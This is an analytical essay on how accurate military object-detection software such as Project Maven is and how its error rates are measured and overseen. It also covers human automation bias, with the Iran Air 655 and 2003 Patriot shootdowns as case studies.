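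"Correctly 80 percent of the time" could mean that the software found 80% of the objects or that 80% of its boxes had the right label. The article doesn't report false alarms, the base rate, the threshold or the sample size. It also doesn't separate the results by class. Drew Cukor had said earlier that year that the project's immediate focus was on 38 classes of objects, according to the U.S. Department of War. If most of the objects in the video were cars, a detector could do very well on cars and badly on most other classes and still reach 80% overall.

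*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong in Somalia, where the team also sent early detectors. Precision there was therefore below 50%. This does not necessarily contradict the 80% figure. If a video contains 100 objects and the software finds 80 of them but also raises 100 false alarms, its recall is 80% and its precision is 44%. The two reports may also concern different trials, since one places the software in the Middle East and the other in Somalia. The operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it, which is consistent with a high proportion of false alarms.

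The second widely quoted figure, from a 2024 Bloomberg report, compares the software with people. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, which summarizes that report, says that in tests Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. Military Times gives the same numbers, attributes them to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published, and adds that Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* instead links the drop to terrain, because much of the training data showed deserts.

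Neither account gives the classes of object, the false alarms, the base rate or the number of images. In a test with only 25 objects, chance alone could move a result of 60% by almost 20 points in either direction, while with 1,000 objects it could move it by about 3. The accounts also do not make clear whether the analysts and the software looked at the same images, or how long the analysts had. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to test its algorithms partly because it had no baseline for human performance, so the 84% may come from a later effort or a narrower task.

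The software could also find more objects than the analysts, despite its lower score, if it searched much more imagery. Maven's developers argued that algorithms could search far more territory than people could, leaving people to check the results. Suppose that both percentages are recall and that the analysts have time to look at a tenth of the imagery. They would find 84% of the objects in that tenth, or about 8% of all the objects, while software that searched everything would find 60%. Whether this was worth having would depend on the number of false alarms, which is missing from both accounts. Analysts who score 84% fail on about one object in six, so they will also make mistakes when they prepare ground truth or check the software's output.

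In 2026, Military Times reported the 60% figure in the present tense, although it was about two years old. The article also used it to support a claim by Ihor Matviyuk, the director of a Ukrainian drone company, that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. His claim is about recall on hidden targets. The 60% may measure something else, and nothing in the article indicates that the test included camouflage.

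Manson reports that detection models became less accurate when they were used in new places. According to *Point, click, destroy*, models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground; in her interview with The Wire China, Manson put the Philippines figure at 30% or lower. In Ukraine, she said, the models failed on snow and could not tell intact tanks from ones with their turrets blown off, and "detection scores" fell to between 10% and 30%. The scores recovered after the team collected new satellite images and had the suppliers retrain the algorithms, but she did not say by how much.

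It is unclear whether those detection scores were shares of objects found or the software's own confidence scores. If the detector's confidence fell because the objects were unfamiliar, that would be a useful warning to the analysts, and the opposite of what happened in the Air Force's test. If the share of tanks found fell while confidence stayed high, the analysts would have had no warning.

Any single figure for Maven is also hard to interpret because the system uses many algorithms. The same review reports that in 2021–22 the team cut more than 1,500 algorithms down to two dozen for use in Ukraine. Each would have had its own error rates for the objects and sensors it handled. An overall percentage is either an average over several algorithms or the result for the one that was tested.

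The latest public figure for overall accuracy seems to be the one from 2024. The numbers published with Manson's book in 2026 mostly concern earlier years. She reports that more recent work on recognising Chinese ships was successfully demonstrated to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but also that accuracy is "not where anyone would want it to be". Spray on the lens can interrupt tracking on a drone boat with a single camera.

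The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, took over Maven's imagery work in January 2023. It claims "high accuracy" for the system on its page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. In May 2025 its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said that one targeting cell had cut the time from sensing to engagement from hours to minutes in an exercise, according to Breaking Defense (2025). A faster cell does not necessarily make fewer mistakes. The agency probably has error rates, since MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that it has set formal criteria for evaluating the accuracy of such models, written a standard model card to document them and accredited two models, one from Maven.

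## Estimating error rates before and during operations

A measured error rate applies only to the images, detection threshold and software version used in the test. An army that wants to know how often the detector is wrong on its own section of the front this week must either assume that the images from there are similar enough to the test images or measure the rate again.

### Who decides the right answers

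Evaluators can be sure of the ground truth on a test range, where they parked the vehicles themselves. But most of the imagery that armies search shows places their staff cannot visit. For those places, a person labels the imagery by looking at the same picture as the software and drawing a box around whatever looks like a launcher.

Maven at first relied on volunteers for labelling, with inconsistent results. Breaking Defense's *NGA slates $700M for AI data labeling; launches standard model push* (2024) reports that NGA, the satellite imagery agency, later planned to ask industry for more than $700 million of labelling work, partly to help train Maven's detectors. More funding can produce more labels, but labellers who have only the image cannot add detail that it lacks.

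Evaluators can check how reliable the labels are by having two people label the same images separately. Suppose each person marks 100 of 10,000 tiles as containing a launcher, and 80 of these tiles are the same. They disagree on 40 tiles, so they agree on 99.6% of all tiles but on only two-thirds of the 120 that at least one of them marked.

Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Two people who each marked 1% of tiles at random would agree on 98.02% of them. If they actually agreed on 99.60%, kappa is (0.9960 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802), or about 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Evaluators can ask a third person to settle the disputed tiles. Dropping those tiles instead makes the test easier, because people tend to disagree about blurred or half-hidden objects, which are probably hard for the software too.

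Mistakes in the ground truth can make a detector look better or worse than it is. The table uses the earlier example of a hypothetical detector that finds 90 of 100 launchers and raises 198 false alarms.

| How people prepared the ground truth | Measured recall | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|
| They made no mistakes | 90% | 31% |
| They overlooked 10 launchers at random | 90% | 28% |
| They marked 10 empty tiles as launchers | about 82% | 31% |
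| They checked only the detector's alarms and wrongly accepted 20 | 100% | 38% |

Mistakes by people labelling the ground truth mostly make the detector look worse if they are independent of its output, but make it look better if the labellers start from that output, because every launcher the detector missed is then also missing from the ground truth and some of its false alarms count as correct.

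Each time an analyst accepts a detection with a click, the army gets a labelled image without extra labelling work, and developers will be tempted to use it for retraining and testing. If they do, they unintentionally train the detector to repeat some of its old mistakes and give it good scores for doing so. To avoid this, evaluators need at least a sample of images, including ones without alarms, that people have labelled without seeing the detector's output.

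### Test sets that resemble the training data

Developers often set aside a random part of their labelled images for testing. This is a weak test for video because consecutive frames are almost identical. If one frame goes into the training set and the next into the test set, the detector can score well by recognising a particular truck on a particular road. Splitting the images by place and date makes the test harder and more realistic.

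Radar research has had a similar problem. For many years its main benchmark was MSTAR, a set of radar images of military vehicles. In the standard test, the training images show the vehicles from an angle of 17 degrees, and the test images show mostly the same vehicles from 15 degrees. Software can score above 99% on this test, but *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduces a larger and more varied set of radar images, describes reliable recognition of any target in an open world as unresolved.

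*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which contains the Pentagon's rules for the operational testing of AI systems, distinguishes four sets of data. Developers train the software on the first, tune it on the second and share the third with the testers. The testers withhold the fourth, the independent test set, from the developers. It must share no instances with the other sets and must include examples unlike the training data. Two frames of the same video are arguably different instances, so the testers still have to check where and when the images were taken. The independent set is also expected to grow over time, which helps because a fixed test becomes less informative each time developers learn their score and adjust the software to raise that score.

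Chance also affects test results. If a detector finds 90 of 100 launchers, its true recall on similar images is probably between about 83% and 94%. That range assumes 100 separate cases. If the 100 images show five launchers photographed 20 times each, the evaluators have learned little more than they would have from one image of each.

### Performance in new conditions

A new theatre or season changes the background, and a new sensor changes how the object appears. Reports of large drops in accuracy for Maven in the Philippines and for the Air Force's missile recogniser are based on spoken accounts, but recent experiments have also found drops in accuracy.

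*First On-Orbit Demonstration of a Geospatial Foundation Model* (2025) tested how a change of satellite affects a model's performance. The researchers had adapted a general image model to several tasks, including finding clouds and floods. They compared its performance on held-out images from the adaptation datasets and on images from another satellite mission, Kanyini. Performance fell substantially on the Kanyini images, most of all for clouds. It fell less for floods, possibly because the new sensor's flood images happened to be closer to the model's early training data. An army that measures the loss for trucks after a change of sensor therefore cannot assume the same loss for launchers.

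*SULAND v2* (2026) examined landmines, which are closer to a military target. It compared several families of detectors on colour images of two kinds of mine lying on the surface, taken from drones and ground vehicles. It tested each detector on images similar to the training set and then on images from different conditions. The detectors ranked differently in the two tests, and larger models did not consistently perform better under the changed conditions. Detectors with similar overall scores could also make different kinds of error.

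If detectors rank differently in new conditions than in familiar ones, a buyer can choose the wrong one. In an invented example, detector A finds 95% of mines in familiar conditions and 60% in new ones, while detector B finds 90% and 75%. A buyer who sees only the familiar test will choose A, which misses 40% of the mines in new conditions, compared with 25% for B.

When a detector performs worse in a new region, the cause is hard to identify because many conditions change together. A move from Afghanistan to the Philippines, for example, changes the vegetation, light, buildings and vehicles. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) criticises earlier work for treating such a move as a single change, and argues for measuring the effect of each cause separately. It also warns that DOTAv2, a standard test set of aerial images, draws too heavily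 on certain places and periods.

*ShadowTransfer* (2026) provides a way to test how geography affects accuracy before deployment, but only for software that finds shadows in overhead images. It includes human-checked labels from several cities at several resolutions, and fixes which places are used for training and which for testing. Armies could build the same kind of test for vehicle detection. Holding out one region at a time would show the range of losses in accuracy, which a single average can hide.

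Error rates can also change because the enemy reacts to the detector. If a launcher crew learns that the software finds launchers beside roads, it can hide them in barns or under nets, and the test images that show them beside roads will be out of date. *DoD Manual 5000.101* requires tests against deliberate attacks, such as tampering with the training data or disguising an object to fool the software. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of radar work, likewise lists jamming among the conditions that recognition software should withstand, but evaluators can test only the enemy tactics they have thought of.

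### Looking for misses during operations

Since no test before deployment can cover all these changes, an army has to keep measuring error rates during operations. Analysts already check the software's alarms. In the invented example, they review 288 alarms and find that 90 are right, which gives them an accurate figure for precision. They can't estimate recall this way, because nobody has opened the other 9,712 tiles, and the analysts' records would be the same whether those tiles held 10 missed launchers, as they do here, or 500.

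Monitoring only reviewed alarms can also make the wrong decision look like an improvement. In the earlier example, raising the threshold improved precision but tripled the number of missed launchers, which a review of alarms alone would not have revealed.

The simplest remedy is to open some of the other tiles at random. Suppose an analyst checks 500, or about 5.15% of them. Each missed launcher has a 94.85% chance of lying outside the sample, so the chance that all 10 do is

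0.9485¹⁰ ≈ 0.59.

After ten hours of work at 72 seconds a tile, an analyst who recognises every launcher has a nearly 60% chance of having found none. The chance rises to about 64% if the analyst spots only 84% of launchers, the rate reported for human analysts in the 2024 Maven comparison.

An audit that finds nothing also leaves room for many misses. If a share *p* of the tiles hold a launcher, the chance of seeing none in 500 random tiles is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰. To get the usual 95% upper limit, set this chance to 5%:

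*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.006.

At a rate of six in a thousand, the detector would have missed launchers in about 58 of the 9,712 tiles, so the audit is compatible with anywhere from no misses to about 58. Since the detector found 90 launchers, its recall could be anywhere between 61% and 100%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 10 missed launchers, the analyst would need to open about 2,500 tiles, which would take 50 hours.

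Results from small audits can be pooled. Auditing 500 tiles a week for ten weeks and finding no launcher would lower the limit to about 6 misses a week, but only if the detector, the ground and the enemy's habits stayed the same throughout.

### Better ways to find misses

An army can improve its chance of finding a missed launcher with the same 500 checks by concentrating them where launchers are likely to be. Suppose that 1,000 of the unflagged tiles lie near roads with tree cover and that 8 of the 10 missed launchers are there. If the analyst checks 400 of these tiles and 100 of the other 8,712, the chance of finding none of the 10 launchers is about 0.6⁸ × 0.99², or less than 2%.

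To estimate the total number of misses, the analyst must correct for the uneven sampling. The analyst checked 400 of the 1,000 tiles near the roads, so each missed launcher found there represents 2.5, and three finds suggest about 7.5 misses. Elsewhere, finding nothing in only 100 checks is consistent with about 260 misses. The plan also depends on a guess about where launchers are hidden. If the developers made the same guess when they collected their training images, the audit will concentrate on the places where the detector already works best, so some purely random checks are worth keeping.

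Analysts can also start with tiles that scored just below the threshold, which finds borderline misses with little effort. However, a launcher under a net may score near zero and would then be among the last tiles they review.

A second sensor can help estimate how many launchers the first one missed if it finds them in a different way. Suppose the camera's detector has found 90 launchers. A radar search then finds 60, which analysts confirm, and 54 of these were already among the camera's 90. The camera's recall is then about 54/60, or 90%, and the estimated total is 90 × 60/54, or 100 launchers. This calculation assumes that launchers visible to the radar are no easier for the camera to find than the others. If another 50 launchers are in sheds where neither sensor can detect them, the estimate will still be 100, but the true total will be 150 and the camera's true recall 60%.

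Later events sometimes reveal launchers that the software missed. When a launcher fires, radar can trace the missile back to its launch point, and analysts can check earlier images of that place to see whether the launcher was visible and whether the software flagged it. Captured documents and prisoners may reveal other launchers. Such evidence can expose a hiding method that nobody had thought to test, but it comes late and over-represents launchers that fired. Analysts can use it only if the army kept the unflagged images and a log of which software version had searched them.

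Some warning signs can be monitored without ground truth. A headquarters can track the number of alarms per square kilometre and the distribution of confidence scores each day. A sudden fall in alarms may mean that the launchers have left or that snow has made them harder for the software to recognise. Staff can't tell which from these figures alone, but the change is a reason to investigate.

### Why damage assessment does not confirm identity

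After a strike, drones and satellites photograph the site, and analysts judge whether the weapon hit its aim point and whether the object still works. They can usually judge both better than they can judge what the object was. A burnt-out truck at the right coordinates counts as a success whether it carried missiles or food. A second explosion may suggest ammunition, but fuel also explodes. The strike may have destroyed the details that distinguish a launcher from an ordinary truck.

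Suppose an army strikes 50 vehicles identified as launchers and destroys 45, but 15 of the 50 were ordinary trucks. The damage report will show a 90% success rate, although only 70% of the identifications were correct. If developers then use the destroyed vehicles as confirmed examples of launchers for training, they will teach the detector that some ordinary trucks are launchers.

The analysts often know what the target was supposed to be, so their second judgment is not blind. They also see only detections that someone accepted and a commander chose to attack, which leaves out all misses and rejected alarms. Recovered parts, intercepted messages or testimony from people who knew the vehicle are better evidence of identity, but an army may be able to collect them for only a few strikes.

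### Who does the testing

In the United States, the armed services' test agencies carry out operational tests, and the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees those of programmes on its oversight list. DOT&E's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, issued in December 2024, requires test plans to include measures such as precision and recall and to describe the data and the software's limitations. Each programme sets its own required level of performance. After deployment, the testers must support monitoring, detect changes in the incoming data and help make it possible to return to an earlier version of the software. These provisions don't mention random checks of images in which the software raised no alarm.

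The manual focuses on software trained from labelled examples, which includes most detectors. It excludes generative AI, so it would not have covered the language model that Maven used to help rank targets. In July 2026, the Department of War, as the Department of Defense is now called, still included the manual in its official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, and recorded no changes to it. A separate guide, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), covers earlier tests, while developers are still building a system.

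CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance. A detector with higher recall could slow a headquarters down if its false alarms overwhelm the analysts. The manual therefore requires testers to evaluate the software together with its users.

NGA runs a separate scheme for software that analyses imagery. It launched the scheme as a pilot in September 2024 to assess how a programme develops and tests its models and how robust those methods are (NGA, 2024). Accreditation is therefore evidence of sound procedures, but a headquarters in a new theatre would still need local error rates. ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026) reports that the agency has since invited companies to submit their models for a 90-day accreditation process.

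Britain's closest counterpart to the Pentagon manual is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024. It has a broader scope, including ethics and safety as well as testing, and requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for their use of AI.

The American rules depend on DOT&E, an office that is now much smaller. In May 2025, defense secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut from 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) cites "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" as the reason. Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

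The number of authorised posts had risen to 45 by January 2026, based on the sum of the unit figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The unit figures for May 2025 add up to only 89, so they apparently omit some of the 126 posts. The oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025. GAO describes several factors behind that fall, so the loss of staff may not fully explain it.

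The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), a critic of the cuts, published a letter that quotes GAO's findings in more detail. Some of the remaining staff had to oversee programmes in fields they did not know. For about two months they also lacked access to the central store of test data, which a contractor managed. GAO concluded that the cuts increased the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortcomings, but this does not show that a faulty detector has reached them.

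Programmes on the Pentagon's faster purchasing route get less of the office's attention. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that only 15 of about 110 such programmes were on the oversight list in February 2026, and that the office's staff feared the services could use the route to avoid legally required tests. In December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations on test policy, including involving testers earlier and testing repeatedly during development. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven. Repeated testing is especially important for detectors because a team can change one within days, as Maven's developers did six times in its first trial.

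Another Pentagon office, which has overseen the responsible use of AI since 2022, had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

Outsiders can now see less of the remaining test results. On 30 July 2026, DOT&E's director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The Pentagon argued that adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. That concern is plausible for a detector, because an enemy who knows it fails on snow or under nets can exploit this. But Congress and the public used the reports to learn whether weapons worked. Readers still needed a Pentagon-issued access card to open them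 at the end of August, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

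## Over-reliance and under-reliance on automated detection

An error rate describes only the software. Whether an error affects a decision depends on the people who review the output, and they can accept incorrect output or reject correct output.

Automation bias means relying on a machine output more than its accuracy and the other evidence warrant. Algorithm aversion means discounting an output more than its accuracy warrants. Appropriate reliance means giving an output as much weight as its accuracy in that kind of case warrants. Complacency means monitoring an automated system less closely than one should, and so noticing fewer of its faults than one would if doing the task by hand.

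Suppose a detector labels a truck "missile launcher". An analyst who opens the image, sees an ordinary farm truck and accepts the label anyway shows automation bias. An analyst who has stopped opening the images is complacent, even if every label that day is right. An analyst shows algorithm aversion by rejecting the label only because the detector once mistook a combine harvester for a tank, although it has been right about nearly every launcher since.

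### Six possible outcomes

Acting on a wrong output is an error of commission, and missing something because the machine gave no alert is an error of omission. The table lists both with the other possible outcomes.

| The software | The person | Result | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises a correct alert | Accepts it | A correct detection goes forward | Appropriate reliance, or a habit of accepting everything |
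| Raises a correct alert | Rejects it | A real object drops out of view | Algorithm aversion, or reasonable doubt |
| Raises a wrong alert | Accepts it | Error of commission | Automation bias, or no better evidence to go on |
| Raises a wrong alert | Rejects it | The person catches the error | Good judgment, or a habit of rejecting everything |
| Raises no alert although the object is there | Does not look | Error of omission | Complacency, or no time to search |
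| Gives an answer the person had already reached | Agrees | Agreement without reliance | The output changed nothing |

Analysts who accept a wrong label from a detector may have made the same mistake without it. Suppose a detector mislabels 20 images and analysts accept 12 of the wrong labels, while other analysts who never saw the labels make the same mistake on 9 of the 20. Counting every accepted error as over-reliance would give a rate of 60%, but the software accounts for only about 3 of the 12 errors. To measure over-reliance, researchers therefore need a comparison group that works without the machine, or a record of each person's answer before they see the machine's.

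*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 experiment in which Mosier and colleagues gave pilots a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% of those who used it did so, although the cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. In a comparison group with a traditional checklist, 25% also shut down the wrong engine, so the automated checklist can explain only the difference of about 50 percentage points.

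### When following or rejecting is a mistake

A person who follows a wrong output shows automation bias only if they had access to better evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues count evidence as accessible if someone with the training expected for the job could have recognised, with reasonable effort, that it conflicted with the output. A second image in a database is not accessible in this sense if finding it takes ten minutes and the analyst has only one minute.

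They apply this to Lavender, the Israeli system for listing alleged militants. They argue that if analysts had only seconds for each name and could not have verified it, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use of the system, not automation bias. That reading would shift responsibility from the analysts towards whoever set the pace of review.

The same authors distinguish weak automation bias, where a person doesn't look at accessible evidence against the output, from strong automation bias, where the person has seen the evidence and follows the output anyway. Their main example of the strong form is a 2025 experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. In 67 of 560 AI-assisted estimates, the experts abandoned their own assessment for the AI's, which improved 29 estimates and worsened 38. The researchers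 reported a 7% rate of automation bias (38 of 560). Because the 560 estimates include those where the AI was right, this rate isn't the chance that an expert would follow wrong advice.

The experiment did not control for how confident the experts were in their first answers, so an unsure expert may have deferred sensibly and been unlucky. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that confidence is irrelevant because researchers judge whether trust is excessive by comparing reliance with the system's actual performance. That comparison works over a long series of decisions but can't show whether trust was excessive in a single one, since a person who always defers to an adviser that is right nine times in ten will be wrong once in ten without having misjudged the adviser.

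Rejecting a correct output can be reasonable for a similar reason. In the hypothetical region where only 10 of 10,000 tiles hold a launcher, 4% of the alarms are correct. If an analyst checks the image and sees a blur that fits a launcher and a shadow equally well, the chance of a launcher is still about 4%. An analyst choosing targets should reject that alarm, and will be wrong about once in 25 times. So the operators in Somalia who disconnected Maven's early detectors were not necessarily averse to algorithms.

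Aversion to automated detection is easier to establish when the machine demonstrably outperforms the person. Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes tended to avoid it even when it did better than human judgment.

### Why people rely too much

One explanation for over-reliance is that relying on a machine saves effort. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students monitored gauges in a simulated flight task, and some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it, apparently because they had relied on the aid to monitor the gauges. Medical students behaved similarly in a 2017 study of electronic prescribing by Lyell and colleagues. In simple scenarios, wrong advice raised errors of commission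 by 65.8% and errors of omission by 33.3% compared with no advice, partly because the students looked up less of the information that would have shown the advice was wrong.

A rival explanation is too much trust, which can come from long experience of a reliable system or from its reputation alone. Before using either, participants in a 2002 study by Dzindolet and colleagues expected an automated aid to do much better than a human one. Explaining why the aid might err raised trust in it, even among people who knew it had made twice as many mistakes as they had. In a trust game that Klingbeil and colleagues ran in 2024, players first judged how likely a partner was to cooperate. Among players who thought their partner very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% did so when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged them to. The same advice from a human expert had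 no significant effect.

Effort and trust probably both matter, in proportions that depend on the task. In early work by Skitka and colleagues, where all the contrary data were in plain view, people who believed computers were superior were much more likely to follow bad recommendations. In 2000 the same group found only a weak link and argued that attention and effort matter more when information is harder to obtain. An analyst who must leave the map and open another program to see the original frame is in that situation.

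A box on a screen also directs attention. In experiments with head-mounted displays, some with soldiers, cues helped people detect the marked targets but drew their attention away from unexpected objects elsewhere. Alberdi and colleagues reported a related effect in breast screening in 2004. When the computer failed to mark a cancer, readers using its prompts were less likely to find it than readers without prompts. The equivalent danger for a military analyst is missing a person or a second vehicle outside the box. An analyst who looks in the right place may still make a mistake. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping products of too much trust. It found little evidence on whether people who make such errors give the contrary information too little weight or fail to take it in.

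People may also feel less responsible for a decision they share with a machine. Michael Hay, a research psychologist for the US Army, warns in an essay for the Modern War Institute that commanders could use an AI recommendation to shield themselves from blame, because being wrong on one's own judgment looks more negligent than following the most advanced tool available. He also notes that crews with automated checklists in NASA's flight-deck experiments talked to each other less before deciding. Skitka and Mosier's group found that two-person crews were no better than individuals at noticing what the automation had missed. The group also found that people made fewer errors when they expected to answer for their overall performance or accuracy.

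People who rely on software to reduce their own risk can appear to have automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers in which many doubted that software for predicting reoffending was reliable but preferred to use it because it reduced their personal and professional risk. Training such people to distrust the software would not change their behaviour, because they already distrust it.

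In the Rosbach experiment, time pressure, which is often blamed for over-reliance, did not make the experts follow wrong advice more often, but when they did follow it under time pressure, their estimates were further from the truth. Lyell and Coiera's 2017 review found that automation bias can also occur without multitasking, for example in people who are only reading a heart trace or looking for cancer in an X-ray.

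Errors from over-reliance are hard to summarise in one number. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt's 2012 review pooled several medical studies and estimated that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. But the same review includes an aviation study with an omission rate of 55% and no errors of commission, while two others found commission errors more common. Experience doesn't consistently reduce these errors. In a 2023 mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong AI suggestions lowered the accuracy of radiologists at every level of experience, and the least experienced were the most likely to follow them. Among the pilots Mosier and colleagues tested in 1998, the experienced ones made more errors of omission.

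Most of this evidence comes from studies in cockpits and clinics or with students. Hay writes that nobody knows the full extent of automation bias in Army units under combat stress, and the few experiments on military samples give mixed results.

### Why a better detector can be harder to check

Improving a detector can make its users worse at catching the errors that remain, and more errors may then get through overall. Suppose a detector mislabels 10 of every 100 objects and an analyst catches 8 of those errors, so 2 get through. A new version mislabels only 5, but the analyst comes to trust it, opens fewer images and catches half of the errors, so 2.5 get through on average.

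If the detector makes *e* errors and the analyst catches a share *c* of them, *e*(1 − *c*) errors get through. In the example, *e* falls by half but 1 − *c* rises from 0.2 to 0.5, so more errors get through than before. A large enough improvement in the detector would still reduce the number that get through. If it made one error in 100, fewer would get through than before even if the analyst caught none.

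There are three reasons to expect *c* to fall. Rare targets are harder to spot. In an experiment resembling airport baggage screening, Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images held one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. The errors that remain after an upgrade also tend to involve blurred or half-hidden objects, which are hard for people too. Finally, analysts have less reason to check, because each check is less likely to find an error. At 72 seconds a label, an analyst checking a detector that is wrong once in a thousand times will work for 20 hours, on average, for each error found. Skipping the check may be a sensible use of time if the label goes into a traffic count, but the 20 hours are worth spending if it leads to a strike.

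Steady performance makes over-reliance worse. People notice more failures when a system's reliability varies than when it stays constant, presumably because the variation keeps them checking.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a system that combines radar tracking, displays and missile control. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, and his report, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), could draw on second-by-second recordings of what Aegis had detected and what each console had shown.

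The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civilian and military aircraft, while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. Seven minutes later, two missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet. It had climbed throughout the flight, stayed inside its assigned air corridor and transmitted a civilian transponder code.

The misidentification began with the equipment that reads aircraft identification codes. The sailor responsible for identification selected the airliner's track as it left the airfield, but the device's listening zone stayed on Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds because it had to be moved by hand to follow an aircraft. The device picked up a military code, probably from an aircraft on the ground whose signal carried unusually far in that day's atmosphere. The sailor reported the track as an F-14 fighter, although the main Aegis system never attached a military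 code to it.

According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, a sailor checked the airline timetable but found no matching flight, partly because the room was dark, the airliner was late and the two airports were in different time zones. One officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised his hand to acknowledge it.

In the last minute, another sailor reported several times that the aircraft was descending, although the recordings show that his console displayed it climbing. The ship's senior air-warfare officer passed the report to the captain without looking at the readout in front of him, and later said he "had no reason to doubt" the sailors. Fogarty suggests that stress led the sailor to unconsciously distort the data to fit what he expected to see, but leaves open the possibility that the sailor misread the display or called out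 distances that others took for altitudes.

No radar fault in Aegis contributed to the shootdown, but the four large screens that the captain used could not show altitude, which appeared only as figures on the individual consoles. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended in his endorsement of the inquiry that the large screens show whether an aircraft is climbing or descending. After the inquiry, the defense secretary announced changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

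Fogarty recommended that crews train with civilian traffic among the simulated attackers. The captain had also reorganised the air-defence team, leaving an inexperienced officer as coordinator and giving the senior air-warfare officer radio duties that distracted him from checking the track.

The senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, head of Central Command, thought the final report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it was probably not decisive, because an aircraft at that height could still attack, this one had not answered warnings, and the captain had less than five minutes to decide. Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis alone.

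The air-warfare officer had better evidence available, so his error was avoidable. The captain's error is harder to call avoidable, because he was directing a gun battle. The captain of a nearby frigate tracked the same aircraft and judged it no threat, but he was not under the same pressure.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, present the case as a bias against automation. They write that Aegis identified a civilian aircraft but a crew trained to be sceptical didn't trust the system. Crowe contradicts the first point in his endorsement, where he notes that the Navy never advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft. Fogarty doesn't list distrust of the system among his explanations for the altitude error. The crew mostly misplaced their trust in each other, though they also overlooked correct data from one part of the equipment and over-relied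 on a stray reading from another.

Press coverage simplified the case in a different way. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that blame had fallen on the operators. That account leaves out a listening zone that did not follow the aircraft and screens that did not show altitude.

The crew's mistake persisted after the event, with several sailors remembering the aircraft at about 7,800 feet. According to the recordings, it was at that height only as it fell, 33 seconds after the missiles struck. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe had at first told the public that the aircraft was diving from between 7,000 and 9,000 feet.

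### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The software had classified the Tornado as a missile homing in on the battery's radar and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, lists several failures. The system that identifies friendly aircraft by requesting a coded reply "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. Batteries received little information from other radars and could be "very much alone". The operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained the crews to trust the software.

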